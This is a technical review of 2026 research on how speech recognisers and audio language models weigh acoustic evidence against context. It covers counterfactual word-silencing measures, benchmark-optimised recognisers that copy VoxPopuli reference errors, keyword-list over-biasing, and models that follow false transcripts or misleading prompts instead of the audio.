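Internal language model estimation removes all the sound at once. To check a dose, it is better to remove only the number and keep the rest of the sentence, including the drug's name. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, with a measure called Acoustic Evidence Contribution (AEC). In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silence the whole clip to calculate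 a related measure, audio lift. They also test whether recognisers restore masked numbers.

To calculate AEC, Sailor and colleagues begin with a recording A and its correct transcript. Alignment software finds where each word starts and ends. They replace the sound of one word with silence, fading the edges over 20 milliseconds, to make an edited recording A′. They then give the recogniser the correct text up to that word and read off the word's probability, once with each recording. For a word made of K tokens:

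AEC = (1/K) × Σ [ log P(token | earlier tokens, A) − log P(token | earlier tokens, A′) ]

The sum covers the word's tokens. Because the earlier text is identical in both runs, any difference must come from the edit. Raising e to the power of AEC gives a factor. For a one-token word, this factor is the probability with the sound divided by the probability without it. If each number in the example of the two doses is one token, the probability of the audible 40 falls from 0.80 to 0.02, a factor of 40. The probability of the 75 under the cough stays at 0.80, a factor of 1.

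Sailor and colleagues count the sound's contribution as high if the factor is above 2. They tested Whisper and five speech LLMs on TED talks, meetings and difficult audiobooks, silencing one word or short phrase in each of 8,927 utterances. The factor was above 2 for 69.8% of the silenced targets, compared with 1.33% of untouched words at least two places away.

The table gives the share of correct single words with a factor of 2 or less, averaged over the three collections.

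| Recogniser | Correct words at or below the threshold | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 33.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 36.4% | 9.8% |
| Voxtral Small | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| MERaLiON-3-ASR | 48.7% | 8.1% |

Granite Speech made the fewest errors but had the second-highest share of words that depended little on their own sound. Across the 18 combinations of recogniser and collection, the rank correlation between this share and word error rate was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship. Eighteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but word error rate clearly can't replace the new measure.

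The researchers also let each recogniser transcribe the edited recordings freely, to see whether it would still write the silenced word. They divided the correct words and phrases into fifths by AEC. The recognisers still wrote 76% to 83% of those in the lowest fifth, depending on the collection, and about 1% of those in the highest.

This confirms that the score predicts what the recogniser writes, although the two results are not independent. If a one-token word starts with a probability near 1 and keeps more than half of it, the word is still more probable than all the alternatives combined, so the recogniser will write it again unless the earlier text has changed.

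These shares describe the researchers' sample rather than ordinary speech. The researchers chose function words such as "the" and "was" for only about 15% of the targets, though these words are much more common in speech. Because function words are often easy to guess, the share of words below the threshold could well be higher in a complete transcript.

### Words that are both audible and easy to guess

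The factor can be below 2 even when the recogniser used the sound. If a one-token word still has probability q after its sound is removed, the factor cannot exceed 1/q, because the word's probability with the sound is at most 1. So when q is 0.5 or more, the factor cannot exceed 2, however clearly the speaker said the word.

For the audible 75, the factor is only 1.25. Comparing odds instead of probabilities would remove the ceiling:

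| Dose written | Probability with its sound | Probability without it | Factor | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, under a cough | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 75, audible | 0.999 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 200 |
| 40, audible | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 200 |

The ratio of the odds recovers the 200-to-1 support that the sound gave to both audible doses. The result would be less exact in a real recogniser, because a tiny error in a very high confidence score can change the ratio a lot. The odds for a probability of 0.9999, for example, are ten times those for 0.999.

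A low factor is therefore best read as a sign that the word's sound was redundant, because the rest of the recording and the text were enough to predict the word. Sailor and colleagues say that a low factor does not imply that a word came from linguistic context alone. A third to a half of words fell below their threshold, and the recogniser would have transcribed many of these correctly even in an unlikely context, but we cannot tell from the experiment how many.

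Averaging over tokens can also hide the contribution of the sound. Suppose a recogniser splits a rare drug name into five tokens. The sound raises the probability of the first token by a factor of 20, and the other four are almost entirely predictable from the first. The average factor per token is then the fifth root of 20, or about 1.8, so the name falls below the threshold even though the sound identified the drug. Recognisers split words differently, which could also explain some of the differences between them.

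Replacing a word with silence can also make the sound's contribution look too large, because a pause in the middle of a sentence is evidence that nobody spoke there and can push the word's probability below the prior. Noise loud enough to cover the word is closer to the cough, since somebody may have said the word underneath it. Sailor and colleagues also tried noise and music, and AEC distinguished edited words from untouched ones about equally well with all three, but they used silence for the shares below the threshold and the survival rates. The sound's contribution can also look too small, because speakers blend neighbouring sounds and traces of the word may remain at its edges after the edit.

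### What live use would require

The method scores only the words of the correct transcript, so it gives no score to words the recogniser invented. A new consultation has no correct transcript, so a live version would have to score the words that the recogniser itself wrote.

In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of the language model in a small speech LLM, rather than parts of the recording, and measured how much the probability of each hallucinated word changed. Switching off self-attention had the largest effect, and on hallucinated words the model's self-attention went overwhelmingly to the text instead of the audio. But they still needed a reference transcript to find those words, because they define hallucinations as a special kind of insertion and identify them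 by aligning the output with the reference.

Software that scores the recogniser's own words must decide which sound to remove for each one. An invented word has no correct position in the recording, but an aligner given "thank you for watching" and a long pause will still place the phrase somewhere in the pause. If the pause is silent, this does no harm, because replacing silence with silence leaves the factor at 1, which correctly marks the phrase as suspicious. But if the noise of a drill causes a recogniser to write "thank you", removing the noise may also remove the phrase and produce a high factor, even though nobody said it. A high factor therefore shows only that the word depended on the sound.

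Checking every word would also take a lot of computing. A consultation of 2,000 words would need up to 2,000 edited recordings. Tsunoo and colleagues found that running the decoder one extra time at each step, to estimate the internal language model, cut transcription speed to between 51% and 58% of normal. A medical product could check only numbers, drug names and words such as "not". It could also silence several words at once, since each edit has little effect on words further away. Ten edited recordings would cover a whole consultation if each silenced every tenth word, starting from a different word, though the scores might be less accurate.

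The software would also need the probabilities the recogniser assigns to a fixed text when the audio is edited. A developer who runs an open model can get these, but a service that returns only its own transcript and confidence scores does not provide them.

Redundant words would still be a problem. Both the audible 75 and the 75 under the cough have factors below 2, so a warning based on the factor alone would flag both, along with perhaps a third or more of all correct words. A second check could look for the word's phonemes in the recording without using a language model, which was possible with the recognisers of the 1990s. It should find the sounds of "seventy-five" in the audible recording but not in the one with the cough. It would probably work less well for words such as "was", which speakers often shorten until little of their sound is left.

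## Do benchmarks reward writing what was not heard?

At least one popular benchmark, VoxPopuli, rewards writing what was not heard. It is a collection of speeches from the European Parliament whose reference transcripts contain many mistakes, and a recogniser that repeats a mistake scores better than one that writes what the speaker said. In August 2026, Lebryk and colleagues at Hume AI reported that the recognisers with the lowest word error rates (WER) on VoxPopuli repeat these mistakes most often. Some recognisers also wrote the correct number after the researchers had silenced it in the audio.

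The researchers tested 11 open models, including Whisper large-v3, Parakeet and several speech LLMs. None is Hume's, but Hume sells voice models. Contrary Research lists a speech-to-speech interface and a text-to-speech system among Hume's main products. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) also presents Hume's own benchmark as a better test of real-world use. Hume therefore has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable. The researchers have published their code, so others can check the results.

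### References that contradict the recording

In one VoxPopuli clip, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript starts at "Mr President". Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that six of the 11 recognisers also left out "Thank you". In another clip, the speaker says "in a role", but the reference has "in a position".

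The researchers searched for such errors by finding places where a panel of four of the recognisers all contradicted the reference. They found 1,113 errors in 745 clips, about 40% of the test set. In a subset that people had checked, the annotators had also marked 93% of the errors the panel found. The researchers scored each panel member only on errors that the other three had flagged, because it would otherwise have scored zero automatically.

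The six recognisers with the lowest WER, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors in the references. The other five had a WER of 6.5% or more and reproduced at most 10%. Part of this relationship is automatic, because copying an error lowers the WER. The errors affect about 3% of the words in the references, so reproducing 30% of them instead of 2% would lower the WER by roughly 0.28 × 3 = 0.84 percentage points, which is more than the 0.7-point gap between the two groups.

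Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) provides independent evidence that the references are poor. The company, which compares AI models, corrected the transcripts of 628 VoxPopuli clips by hand. The average WER then fell by 3.5 percentage points, and Whisper large-v3's fell by 5.1. Only Google's Chirp 2 got worse, by 1.4 points. Chirp 2 may have been reproducing errors in the original references, or it may leave out repeated words that the corrected transcripts keep.

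Of the 1,113 reference errors, 441 leave out something the speaker said, 586 replace a word, and only 86 add one. A recogniser that copies a reference error is therefore not always inventing a word, and the results mostly show that recognisers can disregard what is audible.

### Silenced numbers

Silencing a number is a more direct test of whether a recogniser writes words it could not have heard. The researchers silenced every occurrence of the number in a clip, along with 120 milliseconds on each side. On LibriSpeech's audiobooks, the top recognisers still wrote the exact number about 40% of the time. When they silenced the year in a parliamentary speech about "the 2011 draft budget", one recogniser wrote 2011 anyway.

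Some numbers are easy to guess from the surrounding words. The researchers therefore looked separately at the 62 of 92 silenced VoxPopuli numbers that the recognisers gave a low probability when the whole recording was silent. Cohere Transcribe recovered 36% of these harder numbers, compared with 27% of all 92, and Canary-Qwen recovered 24%, compared with 14%. If the recognisers were only guessing from the text, they should have done worse on the harder numbers. But a recogniser may behave oddly when given complete silence, so some of the 62 may be easier to guess than they seem.

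The researchers also collected European Parliament speeches from June 2026 and new audiobook recordings, all made after the recognisers' training data ended. Several recognisers recovered slightly fewer numbers from these. On parliamentary speech, Cohere's rate fell most clearly, from 18.5% on a subset of VoxPopuli to 7.4% on the new speeches. Canary-Qwen did slightly better on the new speeches (6.2% against 5.1%), although it did worse when the researchers compared the same sentences in different voices.

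### Spellings that sound alike

VoxPopuli always writes "Mr", while LibriSpeech writes "Mister". A recogniser that always uses one spelling will match one collection and fail on the other. The switch rate is the lower of a recogniser's two match rates. It is 0% for a recogniser that never varies its spelling and at most about 50% for one that chooses at random. Six of the 11 recognisers significantly exceeded 50%.

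LibriSpeech has both "any one" and "anyone", depending on the book, and eight recognisers exceeded 50% on that pair. For example, six of the 11 matched the reference for "we should not shoot any one", and nine matched it for "the captain or anyone else". This is weaker evidence that the recognisers respond to the sound, because "any one" is the older spelling and a language model could infer it from old-fashioned prose without any audio.

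### Changing the voice and the surrounding sound

The researchers then changed the recordings to find out what triggers the behaviour. In the clip that opens with "Thank you, Mr President", six recognisers left out the thanks on the original recording. When text-to-speech software read the sentence in an imitation of the speaker's voice, five left out the thanks. With an imitation of a parliamentary speaker from 2026, only Phi-4-Multimodal did, and with a generic synthetic voice none did. The difference between the two imitated voices cannot be explained by synthetic speech often being clearer than a real recording, because both were synthetic.

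The table shows the share of reference errors that each recogniser reproduced. The fresh speeches are the parliamentary recordings from 2026, which have their own reference errors. The other columns use the VoxPopuli clips: unchanged, cut down to the disputed words and the words around them, with eight seconds of unrelated conversation added at the end, and with one layer of the encoder changed.

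| Recogniser | Original clips | Fresh speeches | Clips cut short | Conversation added | Encoder layer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 12% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 15% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 21% | 12% | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21% | 17% | 12% | 3% | not given |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | 19% | 9% | 5% | 20% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 1% |
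| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 9% | 9% | 4% | not given |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 10% | 7% | 4% | not given |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 13% | 5% | 3% | not given |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 14% | 6% | 4% | not given |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 7% | 5% | 2% | not given |

On the fresh speeches, the difference between the two groups almost disappears. Five of the top six rates fall, and four of the five low rates rise. The fresh speeches contain different sentences, so some of the change may be due to a difference in difficulty. Still, the large gap seems to be specific to VoxPopuli.

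Adding conversation to the end of a clip nearly removed the behaviour in five of the six recognisers, although it left the disputed words intact. Adding another VoxPopuli clip instead made no difference. Adding VoxPopuli audio to synthetic speech in the voices of the 2026 speakers had the opposite effect, though a weaker one. Phi-4 then reproduced about 10 percentage points more of the errors than with unrelated speech of the same length, and Canary-Qwen, Higgs, Cohere and Parakeet reproduced 4 to 9 points more.

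To change the encoder, the researchers took 22 fresh parliamentary clips and added either VoxPopuli audio or audiobook speech to the end of each. Encoders mix information from across a recording, so the added audio also changed the encoder's values for the original clip. The researchers averaged the difference between the two versions to get a pattern that represents VoxPopuli's sound. Removing this pattern from a single layer corrected about 90% of the errors that Cohere, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet had reproduced, while removing random patterns had no effect. It corrected fewer of Granite's errors, did nothing for Phi-4 and left Higgs either unchanged or transcribing badly. In the recognisers that responded, WER fell by 25% to 40% against the corrected references but rose against the original ones, so the benchmark would have counted the improvement as a loss of accuracy.

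Some recognisers picked up the words they omitted. In a set of clips that opened with thanks, Phi-4 never transcribed the thanks but included them in 61% of its Spanish translations. Granite included them in 39% of its translations.

Hugging Face, which runs the Open ASR Leaderboard, has begun to address the problem. *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced test recordings that developers cannot download, although the leaderboard's default average still uses only public recordings. The leaderboard has since gained a page showing how often each recogniser reproduces VoxPopuli's errors and switches spellings.

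### What audio lift measures

The researchers also measured how probable each recogniser found the reference wording r, whether or not it wrote it. Audio lift compares the recording x with a completely silent version, x∅, while the surrounding text stays the same:

audio lift = [log P(r | x) − log P(r | x∅)] / number of characters in r

For a silenced number, x is the recording with only the number removed. Cohere's average lift for such numbers was 1.52 per character. At that average, the rest of the recording made a four-character number, such as 2011, about 440 times more probable (e^(4 × 1.52)).

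A positive lift is therefore not evidence that the recogniser heard the word. For a word that is still in the recording, the numerator has two parts:

[log P(r | whole recording) − log P(r | word silenced)] + [log P(r | word silenced) − log P(r | everything silenced)]

The first part is what the word's own sound contributes, which the Acoustic Evidence Contribution is designed to measure. The second is what all the other sound contributes. When the number has been silenced, only the second part remains.

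In the example of the 75-milligram dose hidden by a cough, the recogniser might give "75" a probability of 0.80, but only 0.10 if the whole consultation is silenced. The lift would then be ln(0.80 / 0.10) / 2, or about 1.04. Silencing only the cough would still leave the probability at 0.80.

The rest of the recording could help because later words narrow down the number, or because the voice and the room reveal which collection the clip comes from. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared the same 115 sentences in different voices. Cohere's lift fell from 1.52 on the real recordings to 1.26 with imitations of VoxPopuli speakers, 0.92 with imitations of the 2026 speakers and 0.54 with a generic voice. Later words cannot explain this fall, because they were the same in every version.

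Canary-Qwen, Higgs and Phi-4 showed smaller falls in lift between the real and generic voices, and Granite showed no clear fall. Whisper's lift rose from 0.70 to 1.01, so a positive lift does not show that a recogniser has identified the benchmark. Comparing lift between voices gives much better evidence.

When a number is silenced in the audio, all of the recogniser's confidence in that number comes from its prior. These results show that the prior can include what the recogniser infers from the voice or the room, as well as what it predicts from the text.

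### How recognisers might learn this

Lebryk and colleagues do not know how the behaviour arises during training. In an earlier account of the tests, Ayllon and colleagues interpreted some of the results as memorisation. The August paper leaves open whether the cause is memorisation, leaked test data, developers choosing the versions that score best on benchmarks, or something else.

Earlier work had shown that recognisers can memorise details of their training data. *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and Beaufays, 2022) showed that a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech recordings can sometimes fill in names when they are covered with noise. *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* (Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang, 2024) reported recovering the exact name from about 1% to 3% of training recordings but from none of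 roughly 80 test recordings that the model had not been trained on. The much higher rates for numbers could therefore be a sign of leaked test data, although numbers are often easier to guess than names. Recognisers also reproduced errors when given imitated voices, so they cannot simply be matching stored recordings.

Leaked text seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found nearly two-thirds of LibriSpeech's development and test sentences in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They then trained language models with and without books containing test sentences, and built speech LLMs from these models. The larger models gave the leaked sentences higher probabilities, but their error rates barely changed. Parakeet also reproduces VoxPopuli's errors, and it has no large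 language model that could have been trained on the transcripts.

Another possibility is that recognisers learn several transcription styles and use the sound to choose between them. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, trained a smaller Whisper model on mixtures of word-for-word and tidied transcripts. When 15% to 85% of the transcripts were word-for-word, the model sometimes included hesitations and sometimes left them out. Adding a label for the desired style made it much more consistent. Without such a label, a recogniser that had never seen the test set might still learn from VoxPopuli's public training recordings that transcripts of speeches with this sound omit the opening thanks.

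Style might explain some stranger errors, though it cannot explain how a recogniser recovers a silenced number. In the speech about the 2011 budget, the speaker says "one thousand six hundred amendments", but the reference has "1 amendments". Four recognisers also wrote "1" or "one", which neither the sound nor English grammar supports. EU documents usually use the form "1 600", so software may have cut the number off at the space. If that happened throughout the collection, the recognisers could have learned the mistake from other speeches.

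Lebryk and colleagues note that a recogniser can often legitimately use the surrounding sound. A speaker's accent, for example, can help it interpret an unclear vowel. They object only when the surrounding sound does not justify the reference wording. This distinction is harder to draw for silenced numbers, because a recogniser that identified a politician's voice could reasonably infer which years the politician was likely to mention. Similarly, a recogniser trained on one hospital's recordings might learn which doctor usually prescribes 75 milligrams. It would then be more accurate when a cough hid the dose, but it would still be guessing.

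## Do multimodal models follow the sound or the context around it?

Many models accept text alongside audio, and the text can override the recording. In a February 2026 test, models were given transcripts that contradicted what speakers had said and were instructed to go by the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the transcript in about 17% of cases and GPT-4o in 23%. Models do much worse with tone of voice and background noise, where they mostly follow the text. The lists of names that customers supply to improve transcription can also lead a recogniser to write names that nobody said.

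### Keyword lists and earlier dialogue

If C stands for the text that a customer supplies, the classical rule becomes:

choose the W that maximises P(W | C) × P(A | W)

Context changes the prior but doesn't change the acoustic evidence. It helps with rare names, which otherwise have very low priors, but it can also outweigh clear speech. In the earlier example, the audible dose of 40 milligrams had a prior of 0.02, and the sound raised its probability to 0.80. If the prompt also includes an old note that gives the dose as 75, the prior for 40 might fall to 0.002. The odds of 40 then become (0.002 / 0.998) × 200, or about 0.40, which is a probability of 0.29, so the model writes "75" even though the doctor clearly said "40".

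A keyword list raises the prior probability of every name on it, including names nobody says in the recording. If a mumble fits several names about equally well, the recogniser will usually write a listed one. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) calls the false insertion of listed words over-biasing, and notes that researchers have documented it since the earliest work on such lists.

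In *Contextual Earnings-22*, Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on 15-second clips of earnings calls. Some use keyword boosting, which raises the scores of listed words during decoding. Others use keyword prompting, which puts the list in the model's text input. The researchers ran each system with no list, with only the names spoken in the clip, and with all the names from the hour-long call.

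Every system recognised names better with a list. But several were much less precise with the longer list, meaning a larger share of the listed names they wrote were wrong. This measure also counts a correct name in the wrong place as an error, so it overstates how many names the systems invented. In one clip, a speaker says "Good morning Johan". Without a list, a system from the company Argmax wrote "Yoran". With a list that included both Johan and Julien, it wrote "Julien", which looks more trustworthy than "Yoran" but names the wrong person. Durmus and colleagues work at Argmax, so they have an interest in the comparison, though they include this failure.

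Prompts also caused stranger errors. With "Sify" as its only keyword, Whisper large-v3-turbo wrote the company's name more than a dozen times in a row, although the speaker said it only once, and dropped the growth figures from the start of the clip. With a keyword list, OpenAI's hosted Whisper-1 cut one clip to "Thanks a lot appreciate that", leaving out the names on the list, and transcribed another English clip in Swedish. Its overall word error rate was higher with a list than without one.

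*How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) measured the effect of unspoken words directly. It compared three speech LLMs with two modified versions of Whisper large-v2. At each step, one version checks whether any list entry is relevant and can use at most one. The other adds each entry to its vocabulary as a single new token, so it can write a whole name in one step. The table shows results on earnings calls. The last three columns give the error rate on rare words, such as names and acronyms.

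| Recogniser | All words, no list | All words, 250 unspoken entries | Rare words, no list | Rare words, correct entries only | Rare words, correct entries and 250 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, one entry at a time | 13.5% | 14.3% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Whisper, entries as tokens | 13.5% | 16.0% | 18.7% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 14.5% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.6% | 18.5% | 30.8% | 13.1% | 18.4% |
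| VibeVoice-ASR | 16.7% | 14.2% | 24.6% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

A list of words that were never spoken raised the error rate of the second Whisper version by 2.5 percentage points. Huber and Waibel attribute most of the extra errors to insertions, which occurred because the model wrongly chose the new tokens.

The speech LLMs, by contrast, lost much of the benefit of the correct entries when lists were long. On YouTube recordings, VibeVoice's error rate on rare words rose from 4.2% to 27.9%. But lists of only unspoken words did not make these models worse on the earnings calls, so most of the extra errors were probably missed names rather than inserted ones. The speech LLMs also did better on words near the start of the prompt.

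Huber and Waibel also asked Qwen3-Omni whether each listed word occurred in each recording. On the earnings calls, its yes answers were right for 813 words and wrong for 1,569. If they tested 250 unspoken words on each of the 637 clips, the model was wrong on only 1% of them. But so few of the listed words were spoken that these errors made up two-thirds of its yes answers.

A transcript of earlier speech is another common kind of context, and in practice it contains the recogniser's own mistakes. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, joined Whisper's encoder to a language model and tested the combined model on TED talks. The word error rate was 7.9% with no earlier text. When the model was given its own transcripts of the previous two utterances, the rate ranged from 5.1% to 8.2%, depending on the training method. With three utterances, it reached 12.6% in one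 version. Replacing the earlier text with irrelevant text raised the rate of one of the best versions from 5.2% to 5.6%. These rates cover all errors, so they don't show how many words the model took from the context.

### Transcripts that contradict the speaker

In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) tested how models respond when a transcript contradicts something the speaker clearly said. The benchmark, ALME, has 57,602 of these conflicts in eight languages. Each pairs a short recording with a transcript in which one element is false, such as "his two daughters" when the speaker says "his three daughters". Other items change an adjective or a time, or add or remove a "not". The model then answers a question with two options, one matching the audio and the other the transcript. In the prompt, Billa warns the model that the transcript may be wrong and tells it to answer from the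 audio.

As a control, Billa replaced the recording with a Whisper large-v3 transcript, so the model had to choose between two texts, with the same kind of warning about which to trust. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript in 16.6% of cases when given audio, but in only 1.6% when given the Whisper transcript instead. For GPT-4o, the rates were 23.2% and 0.9%.

The control shows that the models can follow an instruction to distrust one source, since they did so almost perfectly when both sources were text. It also rules out the explanation that the false sentences were more convincing. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the control left out the 6.7% of items on which Whisper had misheard the key word. But even if both models had followed the false transcript on every one of those items, Gemini would still have followed it on 10.6% of the rest, and GPT-4o on 17.7%.

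The control does not show that the models heard the recordings well, which Billa tested separately by asking the same questions with only the audio. Gemini answered 97.2% correctly and GPT-4o 92.7%, and Billa concludes that poor hearing is not the main explanation. This conclusion is more convincing for Gemini than for GPT-4o. A model that cannot make out a word still has a 50% chance of guessing right, so GPT-4o's 7.3% error rate could mean that 14.6% of the recordings were unclear to it. Relying on the transcript for those would be sensible. The last column of the table applies this reasoning to all four models.

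| Model | Correct with audio only | Followed the false transcript | Expected if unclear audio were the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 82.2% | 48.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 44.2% |

All four models followed the transcript more often than unclear audio would explain, but unclear audio could account for more than half of those cases for every model except Gemini.

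Language made a large difference. Gemini followed the false transcript in 8.1% of English items and 31.8% of Chinese ones, and GPT-4o in 11.3% and 42.8%. Faulty items cannot explain most of this gap, because the rate in the text-only control stayed below 2% in every language. Some items may still be faulty, since native speakers who checked 40 per language judged 97.5% valid in English, 92.5% in Japanese and 90% in Portuguese.

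Billa also changed how the prompt described the transcript, using Gemini on the English and Japanese items:

| Instruction | English | Japanese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors | 8.1% | 30.2% | 19.0% |
| The transcript is deliberately corrupted | 2.0% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Ignore the transcript completely | 3.8% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| Transcribe the audio first, then answer | 19.2% | 47.4% | 33.0% |

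Telling Gemini that the transcript was deliberately corrupted cut the rate by 80%. Under the classical rule, the warning gives the text less influence on the prior. But the result may exaggerate the benefit, because there were only two options and the transcript always supported the false one. A model could score perfectly by choosing the other option without using the audio. Repeating the test with correct transcripts described as corrupted would show whether Gemini had used the audio.

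Asking Gemini for a transcription first made its answers worse, perhaps because it copied the false word into the transcription and then relied on that. ALME scores only the final answers, so it does not show how often a false word would end up in a transcript.

Billa also trained different parts of Ultravox on examples where the audio and text conflicted and the audio was right. Training the part that passes sound to the language model raised the rate at which Ultravox followed the text from 49% to 76%. Training the language model lowered the rate to 26%. This suggests that the language model largely determines how much weight the sound gets, though both kinds of training also cut accuracy with audio alone by about 25 percentage points.

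### Benchmarks that need no audio

A model can also do well on an audio benchmark by using only the text of the questions. One question in the MMAU benchmark asks for the source of a "moo" sound, which anyone can answer without listening. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight models, including Qwen3-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, on three benchmarks with and without the audio. They left the audio out instead of replacing it with silence, because silence can change a model's answers.

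On average, the models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy, but these percentages include lucky guesses. Most questions have about four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The last column below shows how much of the accuracy above chance remained.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with audio | Accuracy without audio | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 65% | 45% |
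| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 72% | 42% |

After this correction, the audio accounts for more than half of the models' advantage over guessing on all three benchmarks. It matters more for questions about speech than for those about most other sounds. Without audio, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 39.5% on MMAU's speech questions, but only from 44.5% to 41.6% on MMAU-Pro's questions about sounds.

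The language models usually scored lower on the same questions before they were adapted to audio. On MMAU they averaged 37.4%, compared with 44.6% for the adapted models when given no audio. Training on audio tasks therefore seems to have made the models better at answering such questions from text alone.

A model that answers correctly without audio may still use the audio when it is available. The sound may be redundant, as with the audible dose of 75. These tests mainly measure how much of a benchmark can be answered without audio. Tests where the sound and text conflict are better evidence of which one a model uses.

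### Tone of voice, background noise and the speaker

Models follow the text much more often when the question is about how somebody sounds. Even when the words don't conflict with the voice, they recognise emotion poorly. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, played Gemini 2.5 Pro neutrally worded sentences spoken with different emotions. It identified 34.9% of the emotions from the audio, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, it identified only 15.7%.

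In *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,756 clips in which the words could conflict with the speaker's emotion, the background sound, or the speaker's age or gender. For example, a cheerful voice might describe a loss. In some tests the prompt also made a false claim about the sound. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each case.

| Question | Only the spoken words conflict with the sound | The prompt is misleading as well |
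|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 14.6% | 3.4% |
| Background sound | 14.3% | 7.9% |
| Age or gender | 72.8% | 34.1% |

Even the best model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four emotions, because the text drew it towards the wrong answer. GPT-4o-Audio was an extreme case. It answered correctly 93.6% of the time when the prompt named the right emotion, but repeated the false emotion 94.8% of the time when only the prompt was misleading.

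Gemini 3 Flash did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on emotion (an average of 1.3% against 7.4%) and on age and gender (30.7% against 47.0%), but slightly better on background sounds (5.1% against 3.9%).

Xiong and colleagues argue that the models detect these sounds but do not rely on them. Their evidence is a sensitivity score, which measures how often a judge's verdict on a model's answer changes when the sound stops matching the words. But this score can be high even for a model that ignores the audio. Suppose a model answers "sad" whenever the words are sad. The judge marks this correct when the voice is sad and wrong when the voice is happy, so the verdict changes even though the answer stays the same. GPT-4o-Audio almost never followed the sound, yet its sensitivity score on emotion was 96%.

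Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, provide better evidence by looking inside a model. They gave several models recordings with text that misstated the speaker's emotion or identity, or whether the speaker was being sarcastic. On average, the models followed the text in 78% of these conflicts.

The researchers then studied Qwen2-Audio-7B, which had the strongest bias among the models that could do the task from audio alone. A simple classifier could read the speaker's gender from the encoder's internal values with 100% accuracy, and this information was still present when the audio reached the language model. Yet the researchers estimated that the text influenced the answer about 18 times as much as the audio did. Making the audio signal five times stronger did not help and badly damaged the model's performance.

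Reducing the influence of the text worked better. The researchers first blocked the link between the false claim and the position where the model chooses its answer. This changed nothing, because information about the claim still reached that position through other tokens. They then let the model answer in its own words and blocked its middle layers from attending to the claim at every step. The share of answers that repeated the false claim fell from 100% to 38% for emotion and 43% for speaker identity. The samples were small, so the true rate for speaker identity could plausibly be from 27% to 61%.

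This one model, then, had the information about gender but did not use it. The classifier's result does not extend to emotion, which models may often fail to recognise in the first place. It also does not extend to spoken words, which the best models in ALME usually got right even when the transcript was false.

### Sounds and images that were not there

A question can also lead a model to describe a sound that isn't in the recording. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,000 misleading questions about 3,000 clips of speech, music and other sounds. One is about how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. Half the questions are about the clip itself, and the rest are about related facts, such as who made the recording. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any unsupported claim, which is a broader definition than the one for transcripts.

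Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026, hallucinated in 36.5% of its answers, about as often as the much older Qwen2.5-Omni (36.1%). MiMo-Audio hallucinated in 74.8%. All ten models hallucinated least on speech and most on music. On questions about the clip itself, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was 37.2% for speech, 50.6% for other sounds and 56.8% for music.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers designed every question to mislead. The language model that judged the answers also relied on written descriptions of the clips instead of the audio, so if a description left out a cat's meow, a correct answer that mentioned it would count as a hallucination. Qwen2.5-Omni did well partly because it declined to answer about three-quarters of the factual questions on speech and other sounds.

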